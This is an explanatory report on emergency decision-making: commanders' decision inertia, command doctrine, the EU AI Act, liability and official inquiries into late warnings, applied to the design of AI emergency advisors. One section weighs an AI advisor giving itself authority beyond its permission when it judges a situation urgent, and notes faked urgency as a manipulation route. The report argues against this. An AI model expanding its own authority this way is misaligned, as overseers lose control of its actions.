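Fradera also gives another explanation for the delays, which is that people avoid tough choices because they expect to regret them. The difference matters when designing an AI advisor. A person who is avoiding a decision may need a reminder of what delay will do, but someone who is already thinking about little else may need a reason to stop, and another list of risks could prolong their deliberation.

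In *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison looked for the causes in interviews with 31 commanders in north-west England: 15 from fire services, 12 from the police and 4 from ambulance services. All had served for at least 15 years. Each described a difficult decision with serious consequences that would have been very hard to reverse.

The commanders described two conflicting goals. They wanted to "save life", which called for action, and to "prevent harm", which could mean holding back to avoid endangering their crews or making matters worse. Sending a team into a damaged building, for example, could save people inside but could also endanger the team. Commanders imagined bad consequences from both acting and not acting, so thinking about consequences didn't settle what to do.

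Some of the consequences commanders worried about had little to do with the incident itself, such as legal trouble, criticism from colleagues, relations with other agencies and their organisation's reputation. One police commander said that "we are always all the time clouded by some of the consequences". The official goal didn't always help. An ambulance commander summarised the objectives as "save life and blah blah blah", which suggests that people no longer got guidance from the phrase.

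The commanders said experience and a sense of responsibility helped them act anyway. One police commander said, "I've never been to an incident where I felt I've had enough information." Their explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare experienced commanders with novices, measure how long anyone took to decide, or count how many commanders described each difficulty.

Stress may also affect when commanders are cautious. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 UK fire commanders through two simulated emergencies. In the first, five children had fallen into a remote sinkhole. The standard procedure was to call in a specialist rescue team and make a plan with it. National guidance allows commanders to depart from procedure to save lives, for example by lowering a firefighter with the equipment already there.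 Only 10 of the 43 departed from the procedure.

The second emergency was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with no immediate danger to life. The procedure required one crew to fight the fire and another to protect the first crew's escape route, and nothing in the scenario justified an exception. Yet 23 commanders departed from it, more than took a shortcut in the first emergency, where lives were at stake and the rules allowed one.

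Blood tests and the commanders' own ratings indicated that the sinkhole was more stressful, which fits laboratory findings that stress makes people rely more on rules. But the emergencies also differed in other ways. For example, flat fires are familiar, so commanders may have felt surer of their shortcuts there. Keeping to the sinkhole procedure isn't necessarily inertia, since calling the specialists is a decision. The study also can't show that going in early would have saved the children.

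There is still little research on decision inertia. A 2023 review, *Identifying challenges to critical incident decision-making*, found 56 relevant studies, of which only three were mainly about inertia. It rated much of the evidence as middling or low in quality. The studies describe a recognisable kind of failure, but they don't show how often it happens or how much harm it does.

### When a fast judgement deserves trust

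A commander who acts on recognition saves time, but the recognition can be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, who led the fire study, documented its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they largely agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough that the available cues are linked to what happens next, and a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

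Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, even though they couldn't at first explain how. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

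By this standard, Seattle's dispatchers may learn little from years of nurse-line referrals, since their department doesn't follow those calls to the end. Software trained only on those dispatchers' past choices would also lack information about how the calls ended.

Feeling sure isn't a reliable sign of being right. Kahneman and Klein note that experts can often tell when a scene breaks a familiar pattern, but that people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions come from real experience. Expertise also varies between tasks in the same field. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting routine temperatures than hail. A commander who has handled hundreds of house fires may be a beginner at a chemical store, and may not notice the difference if the fire looks the same.

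That danger was present in West, Texas, on April 17, 2013. At 7:29 p.m. someone reported a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored up to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins, according to the Center for Public Integrity. This fertiliser can detonate in a fire. FireRescue1's *NIOSH* reports that the plant exploded less than 20 minutes after the first responders arrived. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

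According to Kern and colleagues, the visible cues suggested an ordinary building fire, which firefighters are well practised at attacking. They are less clear about what the crews knew, writing first that someone had told the crews about large quantities of ammonium nitrate, and later that information about its presence and quantity was not readily available. In either version, the crews didn't expect the ammonium nitrate to explode so soon.

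The crews had little chance to learn of the danger beforehand. In Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016), lead investigator Johnnie Banks says that training and reference materials did not adequately inform responders that the fertiliser could detonate in a fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* says that similar accidents had happened before, but their lessons had not effectively reached responders in other communities. Board member Ehrlich's presentation, *West Fertilizer / Adair Grain Company Ammonium Nitrate Fire and Explosion*, also lists limited and conflicting technical guidance among the causes.

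More deliberation at the scene would probably not have saved the crews at West. They lacked a fact and the knowledge to interpret it, and discussion near the building would have kept them in danger. The pumping station crews could see that the problem was beyond their ability and sent for help, but the crews at West may have had no unmistakable sign that their fire was unusual until the explosion.

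The crews needed another source for the missing knowledge, preferably before the fire. FireRescue1 reports that investigators from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research agency, recommended inspecting high-hazard buildings in advance. An AI advisor with an accurate list of what each site stored could have warned the crews within seconds of the first call. Without that list, it might have treated the incident as a building fire, as the crews did.

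### One option, a ranked list or a warning

The obvious way for an AI advisor to present its advice is as a list of options with a score for each. Kern and colleagues argue that tools of this kind see little use because they assume a way of deciding that commanders rarely follow. Formal command doctrine often prescribes collecting information, analysing it, generating several options, evaluating them and choosing the best. (UK emergency services have their own framework, the Joint Decision Model.) Software designed around that sequence supplies more data and comparisons, which a commander who is about to give an order has to stop and read.

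The argument fits the interviews with fire officers, but Kern and colleagues base it on earlier literature and accident cases and report no trial of their own. Tools can also go unused for practical reasons. Commanders told Power and Alison that mobile phones often failed at remote incidents, and an assistant that needs a connection would have the same problem.

A ranked list probably suits slower and less familiar emergencies. The pumping station crews had days to decide and no typical action in mind, so a few sensible options might have saved them time. Several agencies planning an evacuation for tomorrow could also use a list to agree on a plan. But for a commander caught in decision inertia, a list may only add to the deliberation, especially if the top two options score nearly the same. In that case, the software should at least state which option it will assume if nobody chooses by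 a set time.

Offering one workable option is closer to how experts think. The advisor could also name the cue that would show the option is wrong, as the absence of white smoke did at the plastics factory. It might say, "Attack from the front. If the smoke hasn't turned white within a minute, the fire is deeper inside." The commander can then start at once and knows what would be a reason to change course.

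That cue must appear early enough to be useful. At West, an advisor that recommended attacking the fire and watching the smoke might have kept the crews in place until the explosion. When the first clear sign of a mistake could be a disaster, the advisor's single option should be safe even if the diagnosis is wrong, such as pulling back and clearing the area. A commander who hears a fluent recommendation may also stop looking for a better one, and a machine's early suggestion could displace a sound first impression.

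Klein and colleagues were sceptical of aids that offer options. They hypothesised that people under time pressure would ignore these aids or perform worse with them, and that aids which improved people's understanding of the situation would help. Their objection applies to a single option as well as to a list. A rested commander at a routine house fire may have a good plan before the software finishes responding, and it may then be best to give no advice.

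A warning that the case is atypical fits this view better. It leaves the plan to the expert but points out what the expert is least able to notice alone, that the familiar pattern may not apply. "This building stores ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire" would take a few seconds to say. A bare alert such as "unusual incident" would leave the commander to find out what is unusual, and could start the deliberation that causes inertia. The warning should name the fact that makes the case different and, if there is a safe immediate action, recommend it. Such warnings also have to be rare, because almost every fire is unusual in some way and false alarms can erode trust.

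So the best format for advice probably depends on what the commander lacks. An expert at a familiar fire mainly needs to hear about hidden facts. A volunteer who has fought few fires has fewer patterns to recognise, so one clear instruction with an early check may be more useful. People who face something new and have hours to decide have time to compare options.

This is all inferred from how people decide without an AI advisor. The interviews support the claim that experts usually consider one option at a time, and the air crash exercise links stalling to unclear goals and a lack of deadlines. Neither study compared advice given as a single option, a ranked list or a warning. Experiments on AI advice under time pressure can test these choices more directly.

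Kern and colleagues' project puts incident commanders through emergencies in virtual reality and records their gaze and heart rate, so it already has much of the equipment needed to compare forms of advice fairly. Researchers could give different commanders the same fire, vary the form of advice, and measure how long each commander takes to give a first useful order. Some of the fires should only appear routine, and in some the advice should be wrong.

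## Who may decide: command doctrine, actions approved in advance and human oversight

A commander who knows what to do also needs the authority to order it, and asking for that authority takes time. Emergency services have spent decades working out who may decide what, and how much they can settle in advance. An AI advisor needs similar rules, because waiting for human approval at every step can take too long, but without any approval the software can do damage before anyone notices.

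### One commander and a growing plan

US responders use the Incident Command System, which grew out of California's wildfires in the 1970s. One incident commander sets the objectives for the whole response. If several agencies or jurisdictions share responsibility, their leaders can form a unified command and set the objectives together, while each agency keeps its own authority. *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a lesson from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, explains that everyone else reports to a single supervisor so that nobody receives conflicting orders.

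FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives five as the best number of people for one supervisor to direct, within a range of three to seven, though it treats this as a guideline. When a supervisor has too many people, the organisation adds another layer. A response can therefore start with one officer and a single crew, and grow without changing its basic structure.

As an incident grows, command often passes to someone more senior or better suited to the role. The outgoing commander briefs the new one on everything needed to continue safely, and everyone at the incident has to learn who is now in charge. If either step is missed, crews could end up following two commanders or none.

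In the first minutes, the commander looks over the scene, makes a simple plan from incomplete information and explains it aloud. A short form records the situation and the available crews, and can later support a transfer of command. In a long incident, planning follows a cycle. The commander sets objectives, the operations chief works out tactics, and specialists check that the necessary crews and equipment are available. The commander then signs a written plan, supervisors brief their teams, and the cycle starts again for the next period. *Planning Process*, an older US guide, requires a written plan for incidents involving hazardous materials and suggests considering one when an incident continues into another period or involves more than one jurisdiction. Commanders can still give urgent orders without waiting for the cycle to finish.

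An AI advisor should change pace in the same way. Three minutes into a fire, one spoken sentence might be right, and a draft plan with annexes would be useless. On the second day, the advisor could reasonably spend twenty minutes checking whether the next day's plan relies on engines that another county has already taken. The system's designers included formal planning because responders had neglected it, and that neglect had led to poor tactics, safety problems and higher costs.

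### The UK's joint model and its critics

UK services divide command into three tiers, defined by role rather than rank. Strategic commanders set their organisation's overall aims and allocate its resources, tactical commanders turn those aims into a plan, and operational commanders direct crews at or near the scene. In practice, authority starts at the scene. Under JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024), the shared guidance for UK responders, the first people to arrive are responsible for the initial tactics, and the tactical commander is expected to set priorities before the strategic commander has a strategy. Anyone who might arrive first should also have the power to declare a major incident, which starts the process of activating emergency plans.

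New police guidance gives the first officer at the scene similar responsibilities. According to Police Professional's *Emergency response guidance overhauled after lessons from major disasters* (2026), that officer assesses the scale of the incident, calls for more resources, sets up meeting points and cordons, and makes sure casualties get medical attention.

The services make decisions together using the Joint Decision Model, a loop of five steps around a central aim of saving lives and reducing harm. At a warehouse fire beside a school, they would pool what they know about the smoke, then judge how much it threatens the children and agree on a working strategy. They would check their powers and procedures, such as who can close the road. They would then choose between moving the children and keeping them indoors. Before acting, they would ask what they expect to happen and whether the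 benefit justifies the risk. After acting, they would review the result, which starts the loop again.

The model's best-known critics are the researchers who studied decision inertia. Power and Alison (2016), in *Joint Decision Making in the Real-World*, concluded that the model was "not fit for purpose". Their evidence came partly from a simulated gun attack at a railway station, in which 50 police, fire and ambulance commanders worked in 13 teams. Police commanders concentrated on stopping the attackers and protecting the wider public, fire commanders on the safety of responders, and ambulance commanders on reaching and treating casualties, yet the commanders believed their goals were consistent.

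Teams that mostly shared positive goals, such as treating patients or finding the attackers, made decisions faster at first but more slowly once the incident became complicated. Power and Alison suggest that "save life" hid differences that the teams then had to work out. They also want the model to separate "save life" from "reduce harm", the conflicting goals that their interviews linked to decision inertia. They think each service should make the decisions in its own field and understand the others' priorities.

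*Critical Incident Decision Making* (Alison, Power and Allen) had already reported a recommendation to replace the three-tier hierarchy with a less centralised structure, though it acknowledged that central command may still suit long-term planning.

These studies identify a plausible problem but don't show that the model causes it. Neither the exercise nor the interviews compared commanders who used the model with others who used a different one. A commander would have to weigh casualties' lives against the crew's safety whatever the official diagram looked like. Power and Alison left it to later research to evaluate directly how practitioners use the model.

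The 2024 doctrine keeps the two goals together but addresses the danger of delay. JESIP tells responders to put results ahead of strictly following the steps, particularly when time is short, and not to let sharing risk assessments delay urgent tasks. Sending people in to save lives is the default unless there is credible evidence against it. JESIP also warns that failing to decide can be life-threatening. These instructions address the criticism that the model forces commanders to complete every step, but not the criticism that its goals conflict.

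The official case for a shared framework dates from the London bombings of 7 July 2005, after which the coroner's recommendations led to the doctrine (JESIP, *Doctrine Review Launched*, 2026). The doctrine is now being fully revised. JESIP's *Doctrine Review* (2026) collected evidence in June and July on the Joint Decision Model and other parts of the framework. A public consultation on the draft will follow in 2027, and publication is due that May.

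### Giving permission before the emergency

Emergency services can act faster without losing control if they settle some decisions in advance. A commander can explain the purpose of an order, which responders call the commander's intent, as well as the task. Suppose a crew is told to keep the bridge road open so that a hospital can evacuate. If a tree then blocks the bridge, the crew can open another road without asking.

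Operational discretion lets a commander depart from procedure when following it would make things worse. Power explains in *Overcoming cultural indecision* that departures are justified if they will save lives, stop the incident from escalating or keep others out of danger. The Manchester Arena inquiry recommended training fire commanders to use discretion, after strict adherence to procedure had delayed firefighters. But written permission may change little, since most commanders in the sinkhole experiment followed procedure even though guidance allowed a shortcut. Power warns that commanders will avoid using discretion if they expect to be punished when it turns out badly. She also warns against pressing them to use it when they really need more information.

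Standing medical orders leave less to the crew's judgement. A doctor signs instructions in advance that state a condition, a treatment, a dose and when the crew must call for advice. A paramedic who recognises a severe allergic reaction can then inject adrenaline without waiting for a doctor to answer the radio. The crew still has to recognise the condition correctly, but the doctor has already chosen the treatment.

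Even armed forces, with their strict chain of command, make such exceptions. A UK service that wants military help must normally submit a formal written request, and most requests need a minister's authorisation. But JESIP notes that a local military commander of any rank can send help immediately if there is an urgent need to save life, relieve distress or protect significant property. Ministers keep control because a standing order sets out these circumstances in advance.

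### An evacuation trigger, from condition to order

A trigger point applies the same method to a hazard that people can measure. In an invented example, a village has one road out, to the east, and wildfires come from the west. Planners add up the time an evacuation needs. The duty officer takes 10 minutes to confirm the fire's position and send the order, households take 50 minutes to get ready, and the last car takes another hour to get clear. The planners add 30 minutes for a crash or a slow start, for a total of two and a half hours. In the strongest wind they plan for, a fire advances 4 kilometres an hour, so they draw a line 10 kilometres west of the village.

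They then write down who does what. If two independent sources place the fire at or inside the line, the duty officer orders everyone to leave by the east road and tells the county commander afterwards. The county approves this plan in spring, when there is time to debate it.

In August, a camera shows fire at the line at 1:00 p.m., and an aircraft confirms it at 1:04. The officer sends the order at 1:10. Households are ready by 2:00 and the last car is clear by 3:00, half an hour before the fire could arrive. A 45-minute meeting before the order would have delayed it until 1:55 and the last car until 3:45, 15 minutes after the fire could have arrived.

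The line's position assumes a certain fire speed, and using it depends on reports continuing to arrive. A fire moving at 5 kilometres an hour would cover the 10 kilometres in two hours and use up the whole safety margin, so on days with stronger winds the line should be 12.5 kilometres away. If reports stop after one that puts the fire 13 kilometres away, the fire could reach the line 45 minutes later without anyone seeing it. The plan therefore needs a fallback action, which here is to send the order if 45 minutes pass without a report.

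Some evacuations will still prove unnecessary. The order is worthwhile if more than one in twenty fires that cross the line would reach the village. This assumes that everyone who leaves on time is safe, and it uses the flood example's losses of 5 for leaving and 100 for staying through the disaster. The planners can reduce unnecessary evacuations by adding an earlier line at which people pack. If that cuts the time to get ready from 50 minutes to 10, the evacuation needs 110 minutes, and the line for leaving can move in to about 7.3 kilometres. Some fires will go out or turn away before reaching it.

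### Four permissions for an AI advisor

An AI advisor could watch the fire and the clock more steadily than a tired officer. The county would still have to decide what the software may do when the fire crosses the line. It could give the software one of four permissions:

- **Inform:** it reports facts and leaves people to work out what to do.
- **Recommend:** it proposes an action, and a person has to approve it.
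- **Act unless vetoed:** it announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone stops it.
- **Act and report:** it acts at once and tells people afterwards.

An organisation can let software act rather than only advise, and still keep the decision, by choosing in advance which actions the software may take and under what conditions. Defibrillators already come in both kinds. A semi-automatic one analyses the heart rhythm and tells the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one warns everyone to stand clear and then delivers the shock itself.

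Suppose gas leaks from a chemical plant and will reach the nearest houses in four minutes. People need two minutes to get indoors, so the siren must sound within 120 seconds. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice a message and another 60 to check it against other instruments. If the message contains only a gas reading, the operator needs 60 seconds more to work out what to do.

| Permission | Siren sounds, operator at the desk | Siren sounds, desk empty |
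|---|---|---|
| Inform | After 150 seconds, too late | Never |
| Recommend | After 90 seconds | Never |
| Act unless vetoed, with 100 seconds to object | After 100 seconds at most | After 100 seconds |
| Act and report | Immediately | Immediately |

The time allowed for a veto has to be long enough for a real check, which takes 90 seconds here, and short enough for the action to work, which means under 120 seconds. A 30-second countdown would give only the appearance of human oversight, because the operator would barely have noticed the message when the siren went off. If the gas were a minute closer, the siren would have to sound within 60 seconds, which is too soon for a real check. The plant would then have to either sound the siren late or sound it unchecked.

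That choice depends on what a mistake would do. A false siren wastes people's time and reduces trust somewhat, so letting the system act and report may be reasonable. An automatic shutdown that cut the heating to a hospital would need a much stronger case. The same AI advisor might inform people about casualty numbers, recommend closing a road and sound the siren itself, so it makes little sense to give it one permission for everything it does.

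JESIP asks responders to record what a specialist adviser recommended, whether the commander followed it and why. Responders could keep the same record for AI advice, and software could add the time of each step. Over many incidents, reviewers could use the log to count how often operators stopped a mistake and how often they approved advice too quickly to have read it.

### When the person in charge can't answer

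Deferral works only if someone is available to make the decision. At the chemical plant, if the system defers when nobody is at the desk, the siren stays off. The designers may never have chosen that outcome, but they made it the fallback by not specifying another.

An overloaded person can be almost as hard to reach as an absent one. If each recommendation takes two minutes to check, one operator can handle 30 an hour. In a storm that produces 40 an hour, ten are waiting after the first hour, and the next one to arrive will wait 20 minutes. The operator can clear the queue by approving everything without checking it.

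Under the US guideline on span of control, a supervisor with five crews already has as many as recommended, and an AI advisor that keeps asking for approval takes up attention much as a sixth crew would. JESIP advises protecting commanders at the forward command point from phone calls and requests for updates so that they can make critical decisions on time. Software requests to confirm routine details would interrupt them in the same way.

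To defer safely to a human, an AI should name the person who will decide, a time limit, a deputy and a fallback action. It should also brief that person, as commanders do when they transfer command. A newcomer could take over from a briefing like this: "Gas leak, north tank, wind toward the houses. Siren not yet sounded. Decide within 90 seconds." With only an alarm and a screen full of readings, the newcomer would have to work out the situation from the beginning.

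Some advice doesn't require anyone's permission. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance isn't taking over a commander's powers, because the man is already free to call one. Rules about authority should limit what software does on other people's behalf, but they are a poor reason to withhold a warning.

### Whether urgency should widen an AI's authority

There is a strong argument that an AI advisor with permission only to recommend shouldn't give itself more authority, even if nobody answers it and it concludes that people will die unless it acts. Urgency is easy to fake. Anyone can type that a child is trapped and there is no time to ask, and an attacker who wants a system shut down has good reason to do so.

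Urgency is also easy to misjudge, because the evidence for it often comes from the same source as the evidence for the danger. A broken gas sensor that falsely reports a deadly leak also makes the leak seem too urgent to check. The software would then act unsupervised on wrong information.

Even a fairly accurate system could make more unjustified exceptions than justified ones. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 10 come from real emergencies in which breaking the rule would help, and 100 contain false or mistaken claims of urgency. A system that recognises nine of the 10 real cases and accepts only 10 of the 100 others will break the rule 19 times, and 10 of those will be mistakes. If false claims triple because people learn that claiming an emergency works, the system will make 30 unjustified exceptions for the same nine justified ones.

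FEMA tells emergency crews not to go to an incident until the proper authorities request and dispatch them, because uninvited help can overburden the commander and make it harder to keep track of everyone. The crews may be right that people need help, but they can't see the whole plan. Similarly, an AI advisor with one camera feed may not know that the commander has left a valve open on purpose.

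The counterargument is that rigid deferral can also lead to deaths. Emergency services introduced operational discretion because no procedure covers everything, and it seems inconsistent to trust a commander to make exceptions but never a machine that may have better information. If the 19 exceptions were all decisions to sound a siren, the nine real warnings might well be worth the 10 false ones. A rule that blocked all 19 would prevent the false alarms, but people would die for lack of the real warnings.

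That reply is strongest when the action is mild and reversible. But it doesn't follow that the software should make the judgement during the emergency. A commander who uses discretion has trained for the role, can usually question people at the scene, and has to answer for the result. A commander's mistake affects one incident, but copies of the same AI model could make the same mistake in hundreds of places on the same day.

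Permission given in advance partly addresses both concerns. The plant's managers can calculate beforehand that nine real warnings are worth ten false ones, and let the software sound the siren when readings from two independent sensors exceed a set level and nobody has objected. The software then acts in time without having to decide whether the situation is urgent enough to break a rule, and others can check the condition it acts on. A typed message saying that people are dying doesn't meet that condition. Someone could still tamper with both sensors, so the permission should cover only actions whose misuse would do limited harm.

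No list of conditions will cover every emergency. When something unforeseen happens, an AI advisor can still call the deputy, the fire service and the next manager up, and tell each of them what will happen if nobody decides. Some people may still die because the software waited. Organisations that accept this risk should review such cases afterwards and add the missing permission where it would have been safe.

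### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes several kinds of emergency software as high-risk. Its Annex III covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch first responders or set their priorities, or to triage patients in emergency healthcare. It also covers AI safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't automatically become a high-risk triage system when someone describes chest pain to it. Some tools that do only a narrow preparatory task, possibly including transcription, can also fall outside the high-risk rules.

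Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, and it calls for oversight that suits the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. On that reading, a system that acts unless vetoed could comply if people were really able to use the veto. A system that acts and then reports would be harder to justify, particularly for an irreversible action. The article sets no time limit for a human response, so an organisation could satisfy the wording and still leave a caller waiting.

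These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations for systems listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator, AKOS. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028.

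Article 46 of the Act makes an exception for emergencies. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, police or civil protection authorities may put a high-risk system into service before they have the usual authorisation. They must apply for it during or soon after the use, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. This is a form of act and report, but the power to invoke the emergency belongs to public authorities, who can be held responsible for using it, and not to the software.

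### Liability for acting and for delaying

Courts often treat making things worse differently from failing to help. In 1997 the English Court of Appeal held that fire brigades had no general duty in negligence to answer a call. But it held one brigade liable because an officer had ordered a building's sprinklers turned off, which let the fire spread. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim by the family of Joanna Michael, whose former partner killed her after police gave her emergency call too low a priority. The family could still pursue a human rights claim.

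Someone who has taken on a task can be liable for delay in carrying it out. In 2000 the Court of Appeal held London's ambulance service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes, without good reason, to reach a woman having an asthma attack. The service had accepted the call and told her doctor that help was coming, so the doctor had no reason to find another way to get her to hospital. A court might reason similarly about an AI advisor that told a caller to stay put while it arranged help, though the ambulance case doesn't settle that.

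Many places also have laws meant to keep fear of blame from discouraging help. US states have Good Samaritan laws that generally protect volunteers from claims over ordinary mistakes in emergency care. Legislators wrote these laws for people, and a company selling an AI advisor can't assume they apply.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove the developer was negligent, but they will generally have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. A slow answer could count as a defect if people were entitled to expect a faster one. Proving that the delay caused the injury would still be difficult, although courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes it too hard to prove.

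Even without a lawsuit, the prospect of blame can slow people down. CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, reports that people tend to regret actions more than failures to act. With a trigger point, others can judge whether the duty officer acted on time, because the county has already approved the decision to send the order when the fire crosses the line. If the fire crossed the line at 1:00 and the order went out at 1:55, the officer has to explain the 55-minute delay recorded in the log.

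## What official reviews say about decisions that came too late or too early

After a disaster, investigators often have to reconstruct events that nobody had time to log, using radio recordings, phone records and interviews to work out who knew what, and when. Emergency services call the result an after-action review, and public inquiries and judges do similar work with legal powers. In four disasters that officials have examined this way, help or warnings came too late. In two other cases, officials sent an alert to people who were in no danger.

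### Responders who held back

At 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of Manchester Arena, as a concert ended. The fire service's control room heard about the explosion within minutes. It called Andy Berry, the duty officer for liaison with the other services, rather than sending the nearest crews. Berry feared that a gunman might also be at large. He told crews to gather at Philips Park fire station, about three miles from the arena, and couldn't reach the police duty officer by phone. Some firefighters drove away from the bombing to reach the meeting point.

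The official chronology of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) shows that others already had the information Berry needed. At 11:15 p.m. a police commander at headquarters told an ambulance commander that the attack was a suicide bombing, not a shooting. No fire officer was in the room. The police asked for one at 11:44 p.m., and he arrived at 12:05 a.m. Andrea Bradbury, a retired counter-terrorism officer wounded in the blast, had also phoned an on-call officer in a neighbouring county three times and reported, among other things, that there had been a single explosion.

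Ambulances from the city's central fire station began reaching the arena at 11:08 p.m. The last living casualty left the City Room at 11:39, a minute before Berry reached Philips Park. A more senior fire officer took command at 11:45, and the first fire engine arrived at 12:36 a.m., two hours and five minutes after the explosion.

The police duty officer, Dale Sexton, had declared Operation Plato, the national plan for a roaming armed attack, at 10:47 p.m. The fire service learned of this at 12:15 a.m. Learning sooner might not have helped much, since a declaration meant for armed attacks could have confirmed Berry's fear. The fire service also needed to hear that nobody was shooting.

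The inquiry found that one victim, John Atkinson, could have survived if the emergency response had been adequate, according to the BBC. He went into an ambulance at 11:50, 79 minutes after the explosion. The inquiry's finding covers the whole response, so it doesn't show that firefighters alone would have saved him, though they could have helped to carry people out. In *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel called his service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". Power blames a culture of fear as well as the strict adherence to procedure mentioned earlier, and says firefighters themselves were willing to take risks. The chronology also suggests a simpler cause, that the people deciding whether to go in lacked a fact that the police had.

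On May 24, 2022, a gunman began firing in two connected classrooms at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, at 11:33 a.m. Officers entered the building about three minutes later and ran toward the shooting, but pulled back when he fired at them. They then treated him as a barricaded subject, meaning someone shut in a room whom police have time to surround and negotiate with. Officers entered the classrooms and killed him at 12:50 p.m., 77 minutes after he started shooting. He had killed 19 children and two teachers.

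Officers kept getting evidence that they had misjudged the situation. A child in one of the classrooms called 911 at 12:10, and officers soon heard over the radio that the room was full of victims. At 12:21 the gunman fired four more shots while officers stood in the hallway, and they waited another 29 minutes after that.

Any of these officers could have acted, because American police have been trained since the 1999 Columbine shooting to confront an active shooter at once. The school district's plan put its police chief, Pete Arredondo, in command, but he later said he hadn't considered himself the incident commander. He spent much of the time trying to find a key to the classroom, though a Texas House committee found that the door was probably unlocked. The committee counted 376 officers at the school, some of whom waited for shields, a tactical team or an order.

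The US Justice Department's 2024 review of the Uvalde shooting concluded that the most significant failure was that officers did not treat the gunman as an active shooter and press on until they got into the room. The Texas committee thought it plausible that some victims would have survived if rescue had come sooner. The case also shows a weakness in approving actions in advance. Officers already had permission to go in, but it depended on how they classified the situation, and once they called it a barricade, a slower procedure seemed correct.

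### Warnings that came after the water and the fire

On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency had issued its highest warning at about 7:30 that morning, and the University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes. The regional government, which could send an alert to every phone in the province, didn't do so until 8:11 p.m.

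Much of the water came down the Poyo ravine, normally a dry channel. The river authority emailed the region at 12:20 p.m. to say that the flow had reached 264 cubic metres a second. At 4:13 it reported that the flow had fallen below 30. Its next email about the ravine, at 6:43, reported a flow of 1,686. Regional leaders later blamed the two and a half hours of silence between those last two emails. The river authority replied that its readings were online the whole time. Both sides could be right if nobody who could send an alert was watching the readings.

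The region's emergency committee had met at 5 p.m., but it focused largely on a dam in danger of failing. Witnesses in the criminal investigation described discussions about the wording of the alert and whether officials could legally tell people to stay at home. The alert went out 88 minutes after the 6:43 email. It told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, although many victims drowned on ground floors or in garages.

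The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, concluded that the alert was late and its content was wrong, and that most of the victims were already dead or beyond help when it arrived. She also rejected the argument that the region had lacked information. She made these findings in orders issued during a criminal case, so they are weaker evidence than a verdict. The politicians concerned have disputed them.

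The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena, a town near Los Angeles. Evacuation orders began at 7:26 p.m. for neighbourhoods east of Lake Avenue, which runs north-south through the town, but did not come until 3:25 a.m. the next day for those west of it. LAist reports that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths were west of Lake Avenue.

The most detailed account of that night is Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). The consultants interviewed 14 people and checked their memories against phone records, dispatch logs and satellite maps. Wind had grounded all aircraft by 6:45 p.m., so commanders couldn't see the fire in the canyons. The fire first moved east, as one there had in 1993, and commanders expected Lake Avenue to leave a wide margin on the western side.

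Reports from west of Lake Avenue started before midnight, and several of them came from firefighters and sheriff's deputies:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire department battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 1:00 a.m. | Deputies start evacuating people west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | A chief at the command post overhears that the fire is moving west, and sees that more orders are needed |
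| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The list of areas reaches the county's emergency operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | The county sends the orders |

Incident commanders chose the areas to evacuate, and staff from the county's emergency management office sent the alerts. So deputies were moving people out almost two and a half hours before the official order, while the commanders who could have widened the order were still concentrating on the east. At about midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a nearby NASA research centre, arrived to warn of a catastrophe if certain buildings burned. That threat took up much of the commanders' attention for the next two hours, but the catastrophe did not happen. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., a request for help at a new address also came in about every two minutes.

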